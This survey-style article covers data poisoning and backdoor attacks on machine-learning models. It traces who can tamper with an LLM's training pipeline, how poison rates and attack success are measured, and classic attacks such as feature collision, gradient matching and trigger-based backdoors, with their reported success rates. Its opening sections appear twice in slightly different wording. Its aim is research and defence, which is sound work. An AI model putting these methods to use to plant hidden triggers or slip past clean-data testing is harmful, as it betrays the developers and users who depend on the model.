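# Data poisoning and backdoors in machine-learning training, and what they mean for data provenance and attribution

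## What data poisoning is, and who has to be trusted when a model is trained

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the research literature, cites the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft designed to learn language from its users and which learned offensive statements from them.

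Large language models make the problem much bigger because they learn from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them written by strangers, and no developer has the staff to read all that text. It therefore helps to identify who could have changed something between the web page and the finished model before asking how an attack works.

### From web page to released model

Most developers keep their training data private, so an open pipeline is the easiest to follow. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of the models' development in *Olmo 3*, and have released the data, the code, and the intermediate and final models.

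Most training data comes from the web. A crawler, a program that visits pages and saves copies, collects it in an archive such as Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. Wikipedia supplies 0.067%.

Site owners are the first to decide what goes on a page, whether crawlers may visit, and whether strangers may post. If strangers may post, the owner is not the page's only author, and Graf and colleagues use this in their attack. Their attacker relies on leaving many comments under other people's articles. The attacker owns no website, has no access to training code or data, and does not know which pages a crawler will collect.

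Dataset hosts must also be trusted. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the content, so whoever owns a domain on the day of the download controls what the user receives from it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this by taking over domains whose registration has expired. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in models, warns that developers may keep trusting such servers and regularly pulling data from them without checking.

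The developer then runs a curation pipeline, which turns a crawl into a training set by extracting, filtering and deduplicating text. The developer controls this stage but relies partly on tools made by others. The Dolma 3 pipeline, for instance, uses an off-the-shelf text extractor and a published language-identification model. Graf and colleagues assume that the attacker can also run the public filtering tools and check a text against them before posting it. Curation also changes how much weight a page gets in training. Ettinger and colleagues drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion and repeated some of the material that scored well for quality, so a planted passage on a well-rated page could go into training more than once.

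Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, ran on that mix for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two much shorter stages followed, one weighted towards mathematics, code and question-answering, and the other towards long documents.

Post-training turned the result into an assistant. It began with supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with good answers. Next came direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for answers that pass a check. More people have to be trusted at this stage. Part of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data is synthetic, so the team also relied on the models that generated it. Other developers pay people to write or rank answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point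 out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, but concede that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of poisoning the web.

The last stage is release. Many developers publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) on a model hub, where anyone can download them. Another developer who fine-tunes the model for their own purpose receives the result of all the earlier stages as a single file from a stranger. NIST warns that attackers can offer maliciously built models this way, and cites research in which the hidden behaviour persisted through the downstream user's fine-tuning. Cinà and colleagues also describe a customer who hands over a dataset and pays an outside firm to do the training. That customer can measure the returned model's accuracy on held-back data but can check little else.

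The people who can most easily reach the training pipeline tend to control the least of it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that pretraining deserves particular worry because anybody can put text on the web, whereas poisoning a later stage takes access that ordinary web users lack. That seems right about who can try, but it is a weaker reason to relax about the later stages, because their data comes from a different set of outsiders. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, consider several attackers who each poison a different stage. In one of their set-ups, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the preference data had almost no effect by the end of training, but poisoning both produced a working attack. A developer who vets each supplier separately could therefore miss a problem that exists only when their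 data is combined.

### Backdoors, triggers and how to count poison

Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks into three kinds. Indiscriminate attacks make a model worse at everything. Targeted attacks make it wrong about a few chosen inputs. Backdoor attacks make it learn a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which can be a word, a visual pattern or a situation. NIST credits the first published example of a backdoor to Gu and colleagues in 2017. They added a small patch to some training pictures and changed the labels on those pictures, and the classifier then put any picture with the patch into the class they had picked.

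The size of an attack can be measured by its poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples, or its poison rate, which is that number divided by the size of the training set. A fixed count becomes a smaller rate as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor both in a model with 600 million parameters, where they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and in one with 13 billion, where they made up 0.00016%.

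Published poisoning rates need to be compared with care because researchers use different denominators. Graf and colleagues count tokens. In their fine-tuning experiments, Sanderson and colleagues use 24,500 examples but calculate the rate from only the 4,500 that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Their "2%" is therefore 90 examples, or about 0.4% of the fine-tuning data.

The usual measure of whether a backdoor works is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. In notation close to that of Sanderson and colleagues,

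$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\, f(T(x)) \in B \,\right]$$

where *x* is an ordinary input drawn from a test set *D*, *T* inserts the trigger, *f* is the finished model and *B* is the set of behaviours that count as a success. Somebody has to decide what falls in *B*. Sanderson and colleagues read the answers themselves, while Souly and colleagues, in their fine-tuning experiments, had another language model do the sorting.

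A high success rate alone doesn't show that a backdoor is precise, because a model that misbehaved on every input would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for inputs that contain something resembling the trigger. A precise backdoor scores high on all three measures, which also makes it hard to notice in routine testing.

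### Attacks on the finished model

Some attacks don't interfere with training but instead use the inputs of a model already in use. The best known for language models is prompt injection, in which input text contains instructions that override the developer's or user's. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in something the model will read while it works, such as a web page or a document.

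Prompt injection is easy to confuse with data poisoning because the same comment under an online article could be used for either. If an AI agent opens the page and obeys the comment, that is prompt injection, and deleting the comment ends it. It is poisoning if a crawler collects the page and the comment influences a model trained on it later. Deleting the comment after that doesn't undo the effect, which is in the model's weights and can show up in conversations unrelated to the page.

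NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input, since someone has to supply the trigger. I would loosen that requirement a little for language models. One aim that Graf and colleagues consider is to make a model answer with nonsense whenever certain phrases come up, so that people cannot get useful answers on a topic. In that case, ordinary users type the trigger, and the attacker never needs to interact with the finished model.

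## What data poisoning is, and who has to be trusted when a model is trained

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds examples, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed two years later. Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the research literature, cites the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was designed to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements from them.

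The problem is much bigger for large language models because they learn from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text written mostly by strangers, and no developer has enough staff to read it all. It therefore helps to ask who could have changed something between the web page and the finished model before asking how an attack works.

### From web page to released model

Most developers don't release their training data, so the easiest training pipeline to follow is an open one. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, with versions of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of the models' development in *Olmo 3*, and they released the data, the code and the intermediate versions along with the final models.

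Most training data comes from the web. Crawlers, programs that visit pages and save copies, fill archives such as Common Crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, and Wikipedia for 0.067%.

Site owners have the first say, because they decide what goes on a page, whether crawlers may visit, and whether strangers may post. If strangers may post, the owner is no longer the page's only author, and the attack described by Graf and colleagues exploits this. Their attacker owns no website, has no access to anyone's training code or data, and does not know which pages a crawler will collect. The attacker relies on posting many comments under other people's articles.

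Developers also have to trust dataset hosts. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content afresh, so whoever owns a domain on the day of the download controls what it supplies. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this through expired domains. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in models, warns that developers may keep trusting such servers and regularly pulling data from them without checking.

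The developer then runs a curation pipeline, which extracts text from a crawl, filters it and deduplicates it to produce a training set. The developer controls this stage but relies partly on tools made by others. The Dolma 3 pipeline, for example, uses an off-the-shelf text extractor and a published language-identification model. Graf and colleagues assume that the attacker can run the public filtering tools too. Curation also changes how much of the training data a given page makes up. Ettinger and colleagues drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion and repeated some of the material that scored well for quality, so a planted passage on a highly rated page could go into training more than once.

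Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens on that mix. Two much shorter stages followed, one weighted towards mathematics, code and question-answering, and the other towards long documents.

Post-training turned the result into an assistant. It began with supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with good answers, followed by direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers with the better one marked. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and earns a reward for those that pass a check. Post-training adds new people who have to be trusted. Part of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data is synthetic, so the team also relied on the models that generated it. Other developers pay people to write or rank answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant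 Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, though they concede that the practicality of this has been studied less than that of poisoning the web.

The last stage is release. Many developers publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) on a model hub, a site from which anyone can download them. The next developer, who fine-tunes the model, receives only a file from a stranger and can't see how the model was made. NIST warns that attackers can offer maliciously built models this way, and cites research in which the hidden behaviour persisted through the downstream user's own fine-tuning. Cinà and colleagues also describe a customer who hands over a dataset and pays an outside firm to do the training. Such a customer can check little beyond the returned model's accuracy on held-back data.

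The people with the easiest access to a training pipeline tend to control the least of it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats pretraining as a particular worry because anyone can put text on the web, whereas poisoning a later stage takes access that ordinary web users lack. That seems right about who can attempt an attack, but it is a weaker reason to worry less about the later stages, because their data comes from a different set of outsiders. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers several attackers who each poison a different stage. In one set-up, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the preference data had almost no effect by the end of training, but poisoning both produced a working attack. A developer who clears each supplier separately could miss an attack that depends on data from more than one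 of them.

### Backdoors, triggers and how to count poison

Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks into three kinds. Indiscriminate attacks make a model worse at everything. Targeted attacks make it wrong about a few chosen inputs. Backdoor attacks teach it a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which can be a word, a visual pattern or a situation. NIST credits the first backdoor attack to Gu and colleagues in 2017. They added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, and the classifier then put any picture with the patch into the class they had picked.

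The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in an attack, and the poison rate is their share of the training data. The same count is a lower rate in a larger dataset. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in both a model of 600 million parameters and one of 13 billion. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the larger model's.

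Published poisoning rates are not always directly comparable because researchers use different denominators. Graf and colleagues count tokens. In their fine-tuning experiments, Sanderson and colleagues count only the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, which make up 4,500 of the 24,500 examples. Their 2% rate is therefore 90 examples, or about 0.4% of the data the model saw at that stage.

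The usual measure of whether a backdoor works is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. In notation close to that of Sanderson and colleagues,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\, f(T(x)) \in B \,\right]$$

where *x* is an ordinary input from a test set *D*, *T* inserts the trigger, *f* is the finished model and *B* is the set of behaviours that count as a success. Somebody has to decide what falls in *B*. Sanderson and colleagues inspected the answers by hand, while Souly and colleagues, in their fine-tuning experiments, had another language model do the sorting.

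A high success rate doesn't show that a backdoor is precise, because a model that misbehaved on every input would also score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for inputs that contain something resembling the trigger. A precise backdoor scores high on all three measures. Routine testing can miss it because the model usually behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

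### Attacks on the finished model

Some attacks work through the inputs to a model already in use, rather than through its training. The best known for language models is prompt injection, in which input text contains instructions that override those of the developer or the user. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in something the model will read while it works, such as a web page or a document.

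Prompt injection is easy to confuse with poisoning because the same comment under an article could be used for either. In prompt injection, an AI agent opens the page and obeys the comment, so deleting the comment removes the source of the problem. Poisoning happens when a crawler collects the page and the comment helps shape a model trained later. Deleting the comment after that training doesn't change the model's weights, so the comment still affects conversations unrelated to the page.

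NIST, writing about classifiers and other predictive models, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input, since someone has to supply the trigger. That requirement is probably too strict for language models. One aim that Graf and colleagues consider is to make a model answer with nonsense whenever certain phrases come up, so that people cannot get useful answers on a topic. In that case ordinary users type the trigger themselves, and the attacker never has to interact with the finished model.

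### What the attacker can change, know and want

Whether an attack is realistic depends on assumptions about the attacker. Security researchers state these assumptions in a threat model, which covers what the attacker can change, what they know, and what they want.

An attacker needs control over at least some of the training data. In the classifiers that most of the older research studies, controlling the data doesn't always mean controlling its labels. In NIST's example of malware detection, anyone can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software decides whether to label it malicious. An attacker who can't set the labels has to use clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example still carries a label that a human would accept. Pretraining text has no separate labels. Whoever writes a document writes both the context and the words that follow it, so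 someone who posts a comment has the kind of control over that comment that the malware author lacks.

The trainer normally controls the order in which examples reach the model. Souly and colleagues varied this order in their fine-tuning experiments, with the poison shuffled in, all at the start or all at the end, but a stranger posting on the web can't choose it. The trainer also normally controls the random numbers that training software uses, for example to set a model's starting weights. NIST lists the random number generator among the pieces of source code an attacker might modify, along with third-party libraries, which are often open source. Someone who can edit the weights directly doesn't need poisoned data. NIST calls this model poisoning, and even a perfect inspection of the training set can't detect it.

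An attacker may know everything about the training process (a white-box attack) or almost nothing (black-box). The white-box case is often unrealistic, but researchers use it to test defences against the worst case. An attacker with partial knowledge can gather similar data, train a stand-in model and design the poison against that. Cinà and colleagues report that such poison often works on the real target too. Olmo 3's open release lets outsiders audit the model, but it also gives an attacker the filters and the training recipe, which an attacker on a closed model would have to guess.

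Attackers also have different aims, which affect who notices the attack. NIST observes that an attack meant only to ruin a model usually shows up in ordinary performance figures. Graf and colleagues focus more on attackers who want future models to repeat particular claims or recommendations to users, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* focuses more on attackers who want an AI agent to take a harmful action in the environment where it runs. Both kinds of attacker have reason to keep the model behaving well the rest of the time.

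### Provenance, integrity and attribution

A developer worried about poisoning can ask about three things for any piece of training data. Provenance is a record of where the data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Integrity means the data has not changed since someone recorded or approved it. (Security researchers also use "integrity violation" in a different sense, for an attack that makes a model give wrong answers.) Attribution is an estimate of how much the data contributed to something the model does.

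Suppose a local newspaper publishes an honest article about cars, and somebody adds a comment with a false claim about one manufacturer's brakes, hoping that language models will learn it. A crawler then saves the page. The archive records the address, the time and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the file and that will almost certainly change if the file does. When a developer checks the page a year later, the provenance record correctly shows where and when it was collected, and the matching hash shows that the copy is intact. Neither check detects the false claim, because the page was already poisoned when the crawler saved it.

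One problem is that the record describes a whole page, while the attacker wrote only one paragraph of it. The hash only shows whether a file has changed since the hash was computed. NIST recommends that dataset publishers issue hashes and that users check their downloads against them. This protects against someone who buys an expired domain and swaps the content, but not against content that was already bad when the publisher computed the hash. Signed records make a log harder to forge, but they don't detect content that was bad from the start either. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* recommends provenance and integrity checks and, separately, ways to detect that a supposedly authoritative source has been hijacked. The newspaper's comment section is a small example of such a hijacking.

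Attribution works backward from a model's output to its training data. If a model started to disparage the manufacturer's brakes, a method that estimates each training document's effect on that output might rank the newspaper page near the top. The developer would then know where to look, but would still have to work out whether the commenter was lying or had had a bad experience with the car. The score also wouldn't show whether anyone had tampered with the file. A file that somebody did tamper with may have had no measurable effect on the model, in which case it would fail the hash check but have an attribution score near zero.

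## How poisoned examples change what a model learns

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average loss over the training examples. The loss function gives each example a number, which is large when the model's output is far from the example's label. Poisoned examples count towards the average like any others, so a correctly trained model will fit them too. The attacker has to find examples that produce a side effect the attacker wants when the model fits them.

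### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

Researchers write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{D_p \in C} \; A\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(D_p) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,y) \,\in\, D_c \cup D_p} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

The right-hand side is the problem the trainer solves. $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the poison, and $N$ is the total number of examples in both. Each example has an input $x$ and a label $y$. The model has parameters $\theta$ and output $f_\theta(x)$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. "Arg min" means the parameters that minimize the average loss, which are written $\theta^*(D_p)$ because they depend on the poison.

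The left-hand side is the attacker's problem. $C$ is the set of poison the attacker can use, which might be limited by the number of examples, how visibly each one differs from a normal picture, or whether the labels have to be correct. $A$, which the trainer never sees, measures how far the finished model is from what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants to ruin a classifier, $A$ is low when the model makes many mistakes on ordinary inputs. If the attacker wants to change one prediction, $A$ is low when the model gives the chosen wrong answer for one chosen input. For a backdoor, $A$ is low when the model gives the attacker's answer for inputs that contain the trigger.

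Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat this as a game in which the attacker moves first and the trainer responds. The problem is hard because the attacker can influence the result only through that response. To improve a poisoned example, the attacker needs to know how a small change to it would alter the final parameters, and how that would in turn alter $A$. The second step is easy, but the first can require tracing the effect of the change through the entire training run. Most of the classic attacks either calculate that effect for a simple model or avoid calculating it for a complicated one.

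### A worked example: ten emails and a spam filter

Some models are simple enough to need no optimisation at all. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not an experiment.

A naive Bayes spam filter counts how many spam and how many legitimate emails contain each word. It then treats every word in a new email as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the filter's training set has 1,000 spam emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. An attacker adds 10 emails, labelled legitimate, that all contain a word found nowhere else in the collection. The filter uses add-one smoothing, which means that it adds one imaginary email with the word and one without it to each class, so that no word ever gets a probability of zero. After training, the evidence from the word is

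$$\frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{legitimate})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{spam})} = \frac{(10+1)/(1010+2)}{(0+1)/(1000+2)} \approx 10.9$$

Before the attack, this ratio was 1, so the word made no difference. Now the word makes an email's odds of being legitimate about 10.9 times higher, a shift of about 2.4 in the natural logarithm of the odds. If the attacker adds the word to an email that the filter would have rated 90% likely to be spam, the rating drops to about 45%, and a filter that blocks anything above 50% would let it through. An email rated 99% likely to be spam drops only to about 90%, so the filter would still block it. The attacker could lower that rating further with more poison, since 100 poisoned emails would raise the ratio to about 92.

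Mail without the word is barely affected, because two small effects almost cancel. The word's absence now lowers the log-odds that an email is legitimate by about 0.01, while the ten extra emails raise them by about 0.01 by making legitimate mail look more common overall.

If the filter had 10,000 emails of each kind instead, the same ten poisoned emails would be a tenth of their previous share of the data, but the ratio would be about 11.0. The count matters here and the rate hardly does, because the clean emails contain no examples of the word that could outvote the poison. This depends on the word being rare. Suppose the attacker picked a word that already appears in 1% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. Ten poisoned emails would then give a ratio of about 1.9 in the smaller collection and only 1.1 in the larger one, because the larger one has ten times as many honest examples of the word.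 (Poison counts for language models are an experimental matter, and this arithmetic doesn't settle them.)

An ordinary accuracy test, which counts the filter's mistakes on held-back emails, would miss this backdoor. If none of those emails contains the word, the poisoned filter will classify almost all of them as the clean filter would. A bigger test set drawn from the same clean mail doesn't help, because it doesn't contain the word either. If the developer instead sets aside a tenth of the poisoned collection for testing, about one of the attacker's emails will land in the test set. The filter will probably agree with that email's label, which could make it look slightly more accurate. To measure the attack success rate, the developer would have to put the word into spam, but only the attacker knows which word to use.

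Among other things, the example leaves out the other words in the ten emails, which would also become slightly stronger signs of legitimate mail. Naive Bayes learns about each word separately, whereas a neural network learns many features together. That difference matters for attackers who can't use wrong labels.

### Making a classifier worse at everything

Early work on poisoning mostly aimed to increase a model's overall error. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a widely used type of classifier. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as it can between them, and only the training points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect where it goes. The attacker adds one point, $x_c$, with a fixed label, and chooses its position to solve

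$$\max_{x_c} \; \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k\, f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

Here $x_k$ are the $m$ validation examples the attacker has collected, $y_k$ are their labels, +1 or −1, and $f_{x_c}$ is the classifier trained with the poisoned point included. Each term is zero when the classifier gets its example right by a safe margin, and grows as the example moves towards the wrong side.

The model in this two-level problem is simple enough to solve exactly. The best boundary shifts smoothly as the poisoned point moves, as long as no training point changes its role by, for example, crossing the edge of the margin, so Biggio and colleagues could calculate how a small move would affect the validation loss. They copied a real example, flipped its label, and moved the copy in small steps in whichever direction increased the loss, retraining the classifier after each step.

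They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Part of that increase came from flipping the image's label, but altering the image as well did considerably more damage than a random label flip alone. When the attack altered a 7 labelled "1", the lower part of the digit straightened to look more like a 1.

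These results are a worst case. One image is about 1% of such a small training set, the results varied a lot between random samples, and the attacker knew all the training data, an assumption Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the attack also suits classifiers that are regularly retrained on data collected during use, because the attacker has repeated chances to supply some of it.

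This kind of attack works less well on deep neural networks. According to Lu and colleagues, earlier attacks worked best on convex models, whose loss has no suboptimal local minima where training can get stuck. Many also produced poisoned points one at a time, which takes too long for a large model. Lu and colleagues try to overcome this by training a separate network to generate tens of thousands of poisoned points at once.

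Large networks can also memorise odd examples without getting much worse at normal ones. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, argue that this ability makes it easier to embed malicious behaviour that stays dormant until particular conditions arise. It is therefore harder for an attacker to ruin a network than to change a small part of its behaviour and leave the rest alone.

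### Changing one prediction with correctly labelled images

Suppose a retailer wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit that email or choose the labels in the filter's training data, but it can get messages into the data by emailing people. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) give this scenario as a reason to study clean-label attacks and show how one can work on images.

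Their method is called feature collision. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, which represent the picture's content at a high level. The last layer then draws a boundary between classes in this feature space. The attacker picks a target picture, which the model should get wrong, and a base picture from the class that the model should put it in. The poisoned picture $p$ is the solution of

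$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

where $t$ is the target, $b$ is the base, and $\phi$ is the part of the network that computes features. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to the base picture, so that a person still gives it the base picture's label, and $\beta$ sets how much this matters.

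*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) explains clean-label poisoning using frogs and an airplane. The poisoned pictures look like frogs and are labeled "frog", but their features are close to those of one particular airplane. Training moves the decision boundary so that the poisoned pictures fall on the frog side, and the airplane ends up there too.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network that someone else trained and retrains only its last layer. They added one poisoned picture to a training set of 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the attack always succeeded. The network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, so a developer who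 tested accuracy would have seen almost no change. An earlier method that used influence functions to design the poison succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

The attack's perfect score on this task may not carry over to other settings, and Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% isn't generally achievable. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one. The attacker also knew the network that computed the features, which is plausible when a developer uses a popular public network but less so when the developer trains a private one from scratch.

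When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a small network, a single poisoned picture failed to make it misclassify the target. In one example, the poisoned picture was of a frog and the target was an airplane. Training changed the earlier layers so that the poisoned frog moved back among the other frogs in feature space, while the airplane stayed with the airplanes. To prevent this separation, they made 50 poisoned pictures from different base images and faintly overlaid the target on each. This worked about 60% of the time when they tried to make the network classify a bird as a dog. Even then, training started from an already trained network.

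Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a way to attack networks trained from scratch. A network learns in small steps, and the gradient of the loss determines which way each step moves the parameters. If the attacker could put the target picture in the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would push the network towards the wrong answer. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can try to make correctly labelled pictures push in the same direction:

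$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^t),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \Delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The left side is the gradient for the target picture $x^t$ with the attacker's label $y^{\text{adv}}$. The right side is the average gradient for $P$ poisoned pictures, each a normal picture $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$ and a small change $\Delta_i$ to its pixels. Gradients vary greatly in size during training, so Geiping and colleagues match only their directions. They do this for one fixed network already trained on clean data, and rely on the match carrying over to a new network that starts from different random weights.

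If the directions stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, each step that lowers the ordinary training loss provably lowers the attacker's loss too. The proof doesn't guarantee that they will stay aligned, since the attacker aligns them for only one network. In one experiment, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, while it was consistently negative on clean data.

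Gradient matching did much better than feature collision when the network was trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and tested the attacks on an 18-layer network. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and the feature-collision objective 1.25%. On ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures, they altered 0.05% of the pictures by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, and gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time. Making the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor. They estimate that MetaPoison, an earlier method that approximates the two-level problem by simulating several training steps, would have needed more than 500 days.

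The method is less reliable against an unfamiliar model. In a standard benchmark, poison designed on one network worked 45% of the time on the same type of network but 8% of the time on VGG11, another type. Designing it on a mixture of networks raised the VGG11 rate to 35%. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet to a Google service that trains models without revealing how they work. The wrong label was the model's first choice in one of five runs and among its top five in all five.

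### Backdoors from wrongly labelled images

The attacks on single pictures need a target chosen in advance, but a backdoor lets the attacker use any input they can add the trigger to. It also needs less mathematics. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, added a small mark to their pictures without any optimisation. The mark was the one feature that reliably predicted the false label, so a network could lower its loss by learning to recognise it.

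Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits and tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. When the mark was present, the network gave the false answer at least 99.91% of the time. Its error rate on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data. They conclude that testing on a clean validation set is not enough to detect the attack, which is the same problem as with the spam filter.

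They also built a detector for American road signs that mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when the stop signs had a small sticker on them. Its average accuracy on clean signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2% depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. The backdoor also worked on a photograph of a real sign near their office. They found parts of both networks that responded specifically to the trigger, including filters in the first layer of the digit network. In the road-sign network, three groups of neurons near the end became active only when the sticker was present.

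Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was the outside firm training the model, so it could change the training settings as well as the data. They report that the attack worked when pictures containing the trigger made up 10% of the digit training set, but an attacker with this much control has little need to keep that share small.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered a much weaker attacker, who could add a few pictures to the training data but knew nothing about the model or the rest of the data. Their face-recognition dataset had about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. In the simplest version, the attacker wanted the model to mistake one person for another. Five slightly altered copies of one photograph, labelled with the other person's name, were enough. The attack succeeded in all ten repetitions,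 and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained on clean data.

A more general version used a pair of glasses as the trigger, so that the model would recognise anybody wearing them as the chosen person. With 57 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time. The attacker could also make the glasses faint in the training pictures, so that people were less likely to notice them, and use them at full strength later. With faint glasses in training, 57 pictures were still enough for one style of sunglasses, but for a large pair of black-framed glasses the attack succeeded only 7.25% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the sunglasses cover more of the face. Glasses that looked similar but lacked the exact pattern never set off the backdoor.

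The 57 poisoned pictures were less than 0.01% of the 600,000 in the dataset, but I think that figure makes the attack look more surprising than it is. The dataset has fewer than 500 pictures per person on average, so about a tenth of the pictures under a typical target's name would have been poisoned. The trainer also drew the same number of pictures for every person in each pass through the data, so the model had plenty of opportunities to connect the glasses with the name, however many pictures of other people there were.

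Chen and colleagues also tested real glasses on five friends, whom they photographed from five angles. Digitally edited pictures weren't enough to make the attack work, so when testing each friend, they added real photographs of the other four to the poisoned pictures. For two of the five, sunglasses worked from every angle with 40 poisoned pictures. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200.

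### Backdoors from correctly labelled images

All these backdoors depend on false labels, which a person checking the data might notice. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reports that when Gu and colleagues' method was repeated on CIFAR-10, 75 poisoned images among 50,000, or 0.15%, were enough for a very successful attack, but most of those images were obviously mislabelled.

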